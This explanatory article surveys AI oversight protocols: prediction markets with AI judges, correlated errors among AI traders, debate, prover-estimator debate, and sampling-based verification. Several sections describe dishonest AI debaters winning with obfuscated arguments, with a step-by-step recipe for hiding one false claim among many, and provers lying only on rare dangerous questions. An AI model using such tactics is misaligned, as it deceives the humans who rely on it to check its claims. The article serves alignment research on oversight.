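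The guarantees cover withholding evidence but not inventing it, so each submission needs checking. Peer prediction is unsuitable because the peers may also be traders, who would want to approve only the evidence that favours their bets. Hossain and colleagues therefore use an AI judge to reject irrelevant, false or duplicate evidence. Traders may challenge a decision by putting up money and writing a counter-argument. The judge then decides again, and challengers who fail lose their money.

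The only check on the judge is an appeal to the same judge. An appeal can correct a careless mistake, but if the judge is consistently biased, a challenger who is right will expect to lose and won't appeal. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a "centralized point of failure" and expect better models to reduce the risk. The market moves the oversight problem from the original question to many smaller questions about evidence. This helps when each piece of evidence is easy to check, as it may be for a test question, but helps less when the evidence is an opinion about whether code is maintainable.

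For markets that do have an outcome, they suggest measuring the quality of evidence by how far it moves the judge's own forecast. This measure would bring back the problem with the seller's two facts. If the judge reacted as the reviewer did, submitting the alarming fact first and the reassuring one later would earn a quality score of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for submitting them together.

### When the traders make the same mistakes

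Markets can improve on individuals because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If eleven forecasters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same errors.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how independent AI traders are. Ten copies of a small Llama model traded on 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. All ten were right, or all ten wrong, far more often than independent traders would have been. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

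Extra traders add little when their errors are strongly correlated. By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.70, ten traders are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding traders cannot raise this above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. In the experiment, markets with 5, 20 and 40 traders were no more accurate.

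Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the same training can improve each trader while making a crowd of them less useful. Qiu and colleagues trained their model with the same technique, so their training might reduce the independence that peer prediction needs.

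Using models from different families lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the problem, because they target mistakes that models are likely to share. The traders also followed a simple betting rule that wasn't the best strategy for the market.

Copies of one model can still combine information if each copy knows something different. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders separate private clues that together determined the answer, and paid them according to that answer. Most teams were three copies of one model. In the two easier settings, the median market probability of the right answer was almost 1. It fell to 0.73 in a harder setting. In the hardest, where traders had to work out what others had inferred from one another's trades, it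 was 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Newer models did better in all but the hardest setting, where they were confidently wrong less often but still ended near 0.5.

For the payment software, this suggests giving the traders different things to examine. Ten copies of a model reading the same ninety files would add little to what one copy provides, while ten copies each running a different test would have different facts to trade on. Someone would still have to check that they reported their results truthfully.

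## What can be done when neither debater can find the flaw?

When Alice gave a false total for the refunds, Bob could find the false subtotal by adding up the list himself. For some questions, though, it is easy to tell that an argument contains a flaw and practically impossible to find it.

For example, a computer can quickly test whether a number hundreds of digits long is *composite*, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but the test doesn't reveal those factors. If the number is the product of two large random primes, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

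Suppose the judge asks whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. Alice and Bob have both run a test that shows it is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. Bob can't tell which, so he disputes one at random and has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing correctly. Alice then divides that range into ten, and his overall chance falls to 1 in 100. After about 300 rounds, they reach a single candidate that the judge can check, and the judge will almost certainly find that Alice's last claim is true.

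Alice's case is an *obfuscated argument*, one known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Bob can present the primality test as his own proof, but Alice can then say the same thing about his argument that he says about hers, that some step must be wrong but she doesn't know which. The judge could probably tell the difference here, because Bob's proof is short enough to check in full. The problem becomes serious when the honest argument is also long.

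### How people came to argue this way

Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates first relied on evasion and ambiguity. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that after they added rules against those tactics, dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

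It is easy to construct an argument whose flaw is hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that the new payment code never charges a customer twice. She picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the library blocks repeated requests". She then makes two claims, first that this statement is true, and second that if it is true, the code never charges a customer twice. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if the library blocks repeated requests, and the first if it doesn't. A reviewer who is unsure about the library can't tell which claim to attack.

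Alice can defend each of the two claims in the same way, which gives her four claims, one of them false. After ten repetitions she has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. She wouldn't need such a formal procedure in an ordinary debate. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who keeps adding plausible subclaims until either the claim under dispute happens to be true or she has enough false assumptions to prove anything she likes.

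Honest arguments in these debates looked much like obfuscated ones. Two of them, each less than half written out, already contained about 30 claims. In the debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim, one side called it practically certain and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who isn't a physicist. A dishonest opponent could say that an honest argument probably contained a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no good way to reject that objection while accepting it against an obfuscated argument.

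One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. After years of solving problems, a physicist may recognise a bad approach because it feels messy, but that feeling is hard to justify to a judge who lacks the experience.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of errors could make its conclusion wrong. They expected many important decisions to depend on arguments that meet neither condition. Their evidence comes from a small group of debaters, and they don't report how often the tactic succeeded. Barnes also said that they hadn't systematically asked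 other experts to look for the flaws. But the tactic needs no special skill, so there is little reason to expect an AI trained to win to miss it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of an objection

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, which is often infeasible. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks claims into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, puts a probability on each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false, and Alice decides which one to pursue. To gain an advantage over him, she has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

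The 2020 rules already let debaters state probabilities. Barnes and Christiano noticed that picking whichever debater sounded more accurate would reward exaggeration. If a statement is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98 times out of 100. They therefore scored the probabilities with a proper scoring rule. But debaters still had to locate flaws, which prover-estimator debate no longer requires of Bob.

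The debate has a fixed number of rounds, d, before the human judge takes part. A number ρ, also fixed in advance, limits how fragile Alice's arguments may be. Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw comes out "yes" with that probability, and Alice earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer. The rounds then count down from d to 1. In round k:

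1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim, pₖ, is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0).
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims, and Bob puts a probability on each of them.
3. A random draw that neither side controls turns Bob's probabilities into a true or false answer for every subclaim. A rule agreed in advance, such as "all of them must hold", turns those answers into a verdict M on the current claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
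4. Alice earns s(M − pₖ)/ρᵏ, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In round 0 the judge answers the one remaining claim. The judge's answer H, again 1 or 0, replaces M, and Alice earns s(H − p₀). A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this step, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate has taken.

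With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening answer, 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the next, and 1 when the judge decides. Before the judge decides, the rewards depend only on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose he gives a 0.2 probability that a module is safe, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for her subclaims then imply 0.7, the verdict M will average 0.7, and she earns 0.5/ρᵏ on average. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his probabilities consistent, but if he keeps an error through every round, the judge will expose it when the stakes are highest.

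### Ten subclaims and one hidden falsehood

In the composite number example with one round of splitting before the judge decides, Alice says the number is prime and claims that each of the ten ranges contains no factors. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime. Alice therefore already loses the opening reward, which she would have earned by telling the truth.

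Bob doesn't know where the factor is. He says that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and he gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Any draw from this distribution contains one false claim, so the rule "all of them must hold" makes the verdict 0. This matches what Bob said about the number, so Alice earns nothing in the round, whichever way she bet.

She must now pick a range for the judge to check. If she says Bob's 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 when the range has no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it has one. Her expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says 0.9 is too high, the gains and losses are swapped, and her expected reward is again 0. Choosing a different range doesn't help, because she knows no more about it than Bob does. If she splits the range again, Bob can give each of the ten smaller claims a 1% chance of being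 false, which leaves her no better off.

In the older kind of debate, Alice nearly always won because of Bob's ignorance. Here his ignorance doesn't put him at a disadvantage as long as he states it accurately and Alice shares it. To gain an advantage, she would need to know something he doesn't. For example, if she had made the number herself by multiplying two primes, she could pick the range that contained the smaller prime, say that 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.9 when the judge found the factor.

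A reader raised this possibility in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol in plainer terms. Irving replied that the two AIs must be the same model or very similar ones, and that Bob should see either Alice's reasoning or everything she was given. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The protocol doesn't test whether Bob knows what Alice knows, so someone has to establish that separately.

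### When an honest argument is too fragile

Spreading doubt over many subclaims also works well for a dishonest Bob. Suppose the number is prime and Alice says so, again dividing the possible factors into ten ranges. All ten of her claims are true. Bob nevertheless gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime and 0.9 to each of her claims, as before. Alice can pick any range and say that 0.9 is too low, but she will gain only 0.1. After three rounds of ten-way splits, Bob's last probability would be 0.999 and Alice would gain only 0.001, so Bob would barely be penalized for the largest possible lie about the main question.

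This works because the argument fails if any one part fails, so small doubts about the parts add up to complete doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with *stability*. A breakdown of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being assigned the wrong truth value, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong. This must hold however the errors depend on one another. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

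If all q steps must hold, then ρ = q. An adversary can do the most damage by arranging the errors so that no two steps fail together. If each step fails with probability δ, the conclusion then fails with probability qδ. This is the maximum, because the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. With ten steps and a 2% chance of error in each, the conclusion can be wrong 20% of the time.

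Arguments that rest on a majority can be far more stable, depending on the margin. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. If 50 of 99 papers do, a single error reverses the result, and ρ is 50. If 66 do, reversing it takes 17 errors at once. When each of the 66 is wrong with probability δ, the average number of errors is 66δ, so the probability of 17 occurring together is at most 66δ/17, which makes ρ about 3.9. Adding more evidence doesn't raise ρ as long as the margin stays the same. Li and colleagues also showed that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied.

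Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to demand stability when people have to make fuzzy judgements. Scientists who combine the results of many studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion survives, and distrust it if it doesn't. Demanding stability seems right for weighing evidence about whether code is maintainable, but a long mathematical proof is supposed to need every one of its steps.

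### What an honest prover can count on

*Completeness* in this protocol means that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum expected reward. If she knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and each of her breakdowns is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next in order to make this true. Let eₖ be the difference between Bob's probability for the claim in round k and the truth. Alice bets in the right direction and then follows the subclaim on which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. That error is eₖ₋₁, so by stability the verdict M is wrong with a probability of at most ρeₖ₋₁. Her expected reward in round k is therefore at least

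(eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁)/ρᵏ = eₖ/ρᵏ − eₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹.

When Alice adds up the rounds, the amount subtracted in each round cancels with the amount gained in the next. The judge's final reward, e₀, cancels the last subtracted amount. The remainder is at least e/ρᵈ, where e is Bob's error on the original question. Alice also expects (1 − e)/ρᵈ⁺¹ from the opening draw. The total is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whether Bob lies at the start, later or never.

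Bob can shrink his error by a factor of at most ρ in each round without contradicting himself, and the growing stakes exactly offset this reduction. In the dishonest defence against the prime number, his error fell from 1 to 0.001 over three rounds, as ρ = 10 allows. If the protocol had used ρ = 4, Alice would have been due 1/256, or about 0.004, but her fragile argument would have earned her only a quarter of that.

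The guaranteed reward is very small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, it is 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096, while the judge's answer alone can win or lose Alice up to 1. If ten things must hold at every level, five rounds reduce the reward to one millionth. Training has to detect a difference this small between honest and dishonest behaviour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed is proportional to the inverse of the reward, so with ρ = 4, training would need some multiple of 4,096 debates to get a useful signal. It would need many more if rewards vary a lot from debate to debate.

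Shallow debates make the reward larger, but they also leave the judge with harder final questions unless Alice divides each claim into many parts at once. Dividing claims this way creates a lot of work for Bob.

### What a dishonest prover can gain

*Soundness* limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. Suppose she answers correctly on a fraction a of the questions. For any strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

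a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computing power. Alice's arguments can be as unstable or obfuscated as she likes. A false answer gains her almost nothing on average, so she does better by giving a true one for which she has a stable argument.

The proof uses Alice's own winning bets to construct Bob's probabilities. It starts by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. If Alice can bet against these probabilities and win on average, the construction adjusts them to reduce her advantage, then looks for another winning bet. Each adjustment brings the probabilities closer to the truth, so the number of adjustments is limited. When the process stops, Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth well enough to profit, even if neither of them knows the right answers.

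Nobody could carry out this construction on questions that matter, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so a Bob who defeats one dishonest Alice may lose to another.

The "fairly small" Bob in the proof can still be very large, because his size contains the factors 2²ᵠ and 1/η². The first arises because Bob must track all the combinations of answers to q subclaims, and with ten subclaims it is about a million. The second depends on how much lying Alice can be allowed to get away with. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an Alice who answers a tenth of the questions wrongly has a ceiling only 1/40,960 lower than an honest one. For that loss to matter, η must be smaller than 1/40,960, which makes 1/η² more than 1.6 billion. This is acceptable in complexity theory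 because q stays fixed while the questions grow longer. It is also an upper limit, and a well-trained model might estimate good probabilities with much less computation. But the theorem by itself doesn't show that Bob's job is feasible in practice.

Completeness and soundness together determine what happens in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob makes his best reply. Alice could secure a payoff of about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, but she can't get much more than a/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she is right on only a fraction a of questions, so a must be close to 1 in equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error allowance that sets how closely the conditions of the theorem must hold. If ε is 0.01, she is right more than 95% of the time.

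This is an average over the questions used in training. In equilibrium, Alice could be right 95% of the time and still be wrong on every question of some rare and dangerous type, as long as such questions make up less than 5% of the total. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for their later protocol, which covers each question separately.

### A theorem that needed repair

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability was flawed. The definition used Bob's probability for each subclaim *given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones*. It required that if all of these conditional probabilities were off by less than a set amount, the conclusion would be off by even less.

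The example of the ten ranges shows why it is risky to carry conditional probabilities into the next round. Bob believes that exactly one range contains a factor. Suppose the random draw goes through the ranges in order and makes the first nine claims true. To remain consistent, Bob must now say that the tenth is certainly false. But the draw gives no evidence about where the factor is, so the real chance that it lies in the tenth range is still 1 in 10. In the first version of the protocol, Alice could choose that range, say that Bob's probability of 0 was too low, and win 0.9 on average once the judge checked it. She would be winning with an obfuscated argument, which the protocol was meant to prevent. Bob couldn't avoid this by treating the ten claims as independent, because his probabilities would then imply a 35% chance that the number was prime, which would contradict his opening answer.

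The July 2026 revision measures the error in each subclaim separately and allows the errors to depend on one another in any way. Errors therefore never shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, because someone can always make the subclaims fail together, so ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims at all. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round.

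As Barnes pointed out at the time, the first preprint's definition excluded fragile arguments, in which every step must hold. The revised theorem admits them with ρ = q, but Alice's guaranteed reward then falls by a factor of q with every round, so deep arguments of this kind are still out of reach in practice.

### Does this solve the problem that Barnes described?

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was "a bit misleading". The original difficulty was telling a long, fragile, honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge can always be safe by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, but then the honest argument also loses.

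Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, questioned this. He argued that even if Barnes had always understood the problem as a threat to completeness, most other people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't, and the result should be significant for them. Barnes replied that the new protocol still didn't handle the examples in the 2020 post.

Under the older rules, a liar could win with an obfuscated argument. It took real work to design rewards that prevent this without requiring Bob to do the impossible. But the judge still can't tell the number that is prime from the one that isn't, and prover-estimator debate deals with this by giving very little reward for either argument.

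Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. They argue that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If an honest Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol won't reward her for telling the truth or for lying. Developers could also check her average reward. If it stays well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, training hasn't succeeded and they shouldn't rely on her answers. This check works only if Bob is a good estimator, because a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward against a poor one.

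Usefulness and safety become harder to distinguish once developers try to make arguments stable. One way to do this is to replace each single judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. The mathematician John von Neumann developed this technique in the 1950s to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice would present many tests and claim that most of them show that the payment code handles dropped connections, rather than relying on one test.

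The vote can be trusted only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all the tests run in the same simulated network, and the simulation never drops a connection halfway through a payment, they can all pass even though the code is faulty. The argument would then be stable but its conclusion false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety in this case depends on an assumption the protocol doesn't check, and that a human judge may have to decide whether the evidence is independent. They leave open how a judge could do this in general.

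A related weakness is that the judge can make mistakes. One commenter imagined people who always rate gloomy statements as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer towards statements that the judge will get wrong. Bob would then lose whether he predicted the truth or contradicted himself to match the judge. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He sees debate as a fast way of carrying out a very large number of human judgements, and speeding them up doesn't help if the full set would give a bad answer.

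Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are harder to construct than the 2020 recipe makes them seem or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument if they look for one. The physics debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. There are probably exceptions, such as an AI that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation and has no compact way to justify its choice of words.

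The other possibility is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters *would* find a flaw if there were one. In the primality test example, the debaters know enough mathematics to quickly check any proposed lemma, so their failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas their failure to find a factor in the ten ranges example is no evidence. A protocol that made this distinction could accept some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

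### An attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models as the prover and the estimator, starting both from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and divided that claim into subclaims, the estimator assigned probabilities to the subclaims, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

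The prover and estimator learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 over about 100 rounds of training, with no clear upward trend. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 every time, even though it could read the passage.

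The estimator's task was easier than the one in the theory. Guan and Hou trained it directly on stronger models' judgments of whether each subclaim was true, whereas the protocol is meant for cases in which nobody can supply those labels. They say that their results don't refute the theory, and that they didn't test obfuscation because learning failed even without an adversary. The theorem also assumes a model that can write relevant subclaims, which theirs couldn't yet do. The experiment can't support their claim that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, because they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes.

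Guan and Hou recommend first making sure that the judge's answers are reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two roles together. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws would come last. Irving has called for datasets that probe obfuscated arguments, because he thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer a few thorough debates with well-trained human judges, and would ask whether the judges are right nearly every time instead of whether they do slightly better than a baseline.

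## Can a few spot checks suffice, and is a second AI needed to choose them?

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but he has to assign good probabilities to her subclaims. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same stable arguments in which Bob has to do even less. He picks subclaims at random, and if the argument is stable, he will pick a lie reasonably often.

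In their example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob draws one paper at random from the two thirds she counts as support, which he can do without having read any of them. The chance that she lied about that paper is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or 1/4.

Suppose instead that Alice says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single lie could now have decided the result, and Bob's chance of picking it for a check may be only 1/50. So that Bob doesn't have to rely on finding the lie, the protocol sets a limit, ρ, on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts. If Bob shows that Alice's argument exceeds this limit, she loses immediately.

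The judge may be unable to tell whether a single paper is sound, so the debate can continue for several levels. At each level, Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and answers all of them, and these answers must imply her answer about the claim. Bob checks the sensitivity and then draws one subclaim, which Alice must defend next. After the last level, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

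With ρ = 4, when a claim is false, Bob reaches a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. Over three levels, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. One run is of little use, but with about 190 runs Bob will catch a lying Alice 95% of the time. By comparison, if each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean answering 970,299 questions.

Fragile arguments still require many runs. With ρ = 10, as in the composite number example, three levels would need about 3,000 runs, and the full 300 levels would be infeasible.

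Sampling also can't reveal papers that Alice has left out. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily confirm that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. In the example, they would have to check that the 99 papers are the relevant ones and that a majority is the right test. An AI that chose papers selectively could win even if all its answers were true.

### Where Bob should look

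In a majority vote, every supporting paper counts equally, so Bob can choose which ones to check with equal probability. In other arguments, some parts matter more than others. Li and colleagues find the best way to sample these parts using *fractional block sensitivity*, the quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to stability.

Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each of the q subclaims a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, and solves this problem:

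minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, such that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. Finding it is a *linear program*, a problem whose goal and constraints are all weighted sums. Bob then draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies must form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore sum to at least 1. If all the weights together sum to no more than ρ, Bob's chance of drawing a lie is at least 1/ρ.

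Suppose Alice claims that the payment code handles dropped connections. Her argument is that the tests ran on the same library version as the live system, and that 66 of 99 tests passed. A lie about the version alone would make the conclusion false, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1. A majority of tests would still have passed unless she lied about at least 17 of the 66, so each of the 66 test results needs a weight of 1/17. The total is 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, so Bob should check the library version about 20% of the time and each of the 66 tests about 1.2% of the time.

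If Alice lies, she wants to choose her lies at random so that no single subclaim is false very often. She can give each sensitive set B a weight w_B and maximize the total weight, provided that the sets containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. By a standard theorem about linear programs, her maximum equals Bob's minimum. If that value is ρ, she can keep the chance that any given subclaim is false down to 1/ρ, and Bob can ensure that she does no better.

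### Honesty on every single question

In the sampling protocol, unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob's instructions are the same whatever Alice does. If he follows them and her answer to a question is false, he has at least the calculated chance of winning on that question. This holds even if Alice is dishonest only about some rare and dangerous type of question.

An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, because Bob can't find a false answer or more sensitivity than the rules allow. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides. This is strictly true for Alice, but true for Bob only over many repetitions. In a single run, a Bob who happened to know where the lie was would do better to choose it than to draw at random.

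### Why fewer checks won't do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than Bob's sampling on the same kind of argument. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the argument has d levels. However a checker chooses its m questions, someone could change the answers so that the conclusion is reversed but the checker's probability of accepting it changes by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time both with and without the change, the checker must ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58 questions, compared with about 190 for Bob's sampling.

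The proof is based on how often the checker asks each final question. By the same reasoning that lets a liar spread out her lies, some set of answers determines the conclusion but is unlikely to be checked, so the checker usually misses changes to those answers. Seeing the whole argument in advance doesn't help the checker, and neither does any amount of conversation with Alice. The theorem assumes that no final question appears twice.

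The 58 questions include any whose answers Bob gets by predicting what people would say. If Bob could predict all 970,299 answers, he could find a false one and show it to the judge, who would then answer just one question, as in doubly-efficient debate. The theorem therefore limits the total work of checking but doesn't directly limit the time people spend.

It also assumes that the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. Li and colleagues think researchers must relax this assumption before debate can cover a wider range of problems. In computer science, provers and verifiers benefit greatly from inspecting the program that settles a question, but nobody can inspect human judgement this way.

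### Why one prover isn't enough for every task

In the sampling protocol, Bob only solves a linear program and draws at random. The judge's own software could do both, which raises the question of whether oversight needs a second AI.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without a second AI in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. Supporters of debate would reply that training is supposed to produce the truthful debater, but the theorems apply only once training has done so.

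Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A long logical claim becomes a claim about polynomials, which the verifier can test at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so a lie that affected only one case of the original claim now shows up almost everywhere. If the verifier picks one of a million numbers at random, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

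Human judgement can't be extended in this way. A person can say whether a customer would understand that a button charges their card, but that question has no meaning at a value such as x = 7. The method therefore fails whenever the task includes questions that people must answer.

A result *relativises* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE relativises, because the debaters only take turns making moves, and the final check can include a question to a person. The theorem about single provers does not relativise. Chen and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

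Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, showed that no other single-prover method can fill the gap completely. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle gives each question a random but fixed answer. For any t, some t-step tasks require the verifier to ask a number of questions roughly proportional to t, so checking the result saves little over doing the task. This is true even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the verifier only has to resist cheats with limited computing power.

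To see why, suppose the result depends on whether the number of yeses among 1,000 answers is even. Changing any one answer reverses the result, and a verifier who asks 100 of the questions will miss a single changed answer 90% of the time. In a debate, an honest opponent could point to the changed answer.

People's answers aren't random, and someone who knows a few of them can often guess others. The theorem rules out a method that works for every task and every oracle, but not methods that use some structure in the task or the answers.

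### Sixty random checks

Chen and colleagues first assume that the task is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. They think this is a natural requirement when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway.

Suppose that Alice's conclusion about the payment software depends on 10,000 small judgements, such as whether a customer would understand each message, and that the procedure is 5% robust. To defend a false conclusion, she has to misreport more than 500 of them. The verifier picks 60 at random and asks people about them. The chance of missing every lie is less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. With 10 million judgements, 60 checks would give the same bound.

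This simple version leaves out two safeguards. The first is that Alice must fix all her answers before she learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, she could answer those 60 questions truthfully and lie about the rest. In the most efficient protocol, she sends a cryptographic hash of her list, which is a short string computed from it. To change the list without changing the hash, she would have to break the cryptography.

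Alice must also have asked the right questions. Otherwise, if the procedure calls for a judgement about the payment button, she could ask about a harmless menu instead and report the answer truthfully. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the verifier can't list them all in advance. Alice therefore has to prove that, given the answers she reports, the procedure would ask exactly these questions and reach her conclusion. That proof involves no further human judgement, so established methods can handle it.

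For a robustness of 5%, the published protocol uses 40 random checks and guarantees only that cheating succeeds less than half the time. Repeating the protocol strengthens this guarantee. Chen and colleagues also give versions that withstand provers with unlimited computing power. In these versions, the verifier's computation still grows with the number of judgements, though the number of questions people must answer need not grow.

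Robustness is closely related to the sensitivity limit in Li and colleagues' protocol, but robustness treats every answer alike. Suppose all three levels of the literature example split 66 to 33. A false conclusion then requires at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers among the 970,299 final questions, or about 0.5%. A verifier who picked final questions uniformly at random would need about 590 checks for a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Bob needs fewer than 190 because he follows only the subclaims that Alice's conclusion depends on.

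### What robustness leaves for people to get right

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with isolated mistakes but not with ones that everyone shares.

Human errors also use up some of the tolerance. Suppose a procedure reaches the right conclusion despite errors in 5% of the judgements, but people get 3% wrong. Alice then needs to misreport only a little over 2% to reach a false conclusion, and the verifier needs about 150 checks instead of 60.

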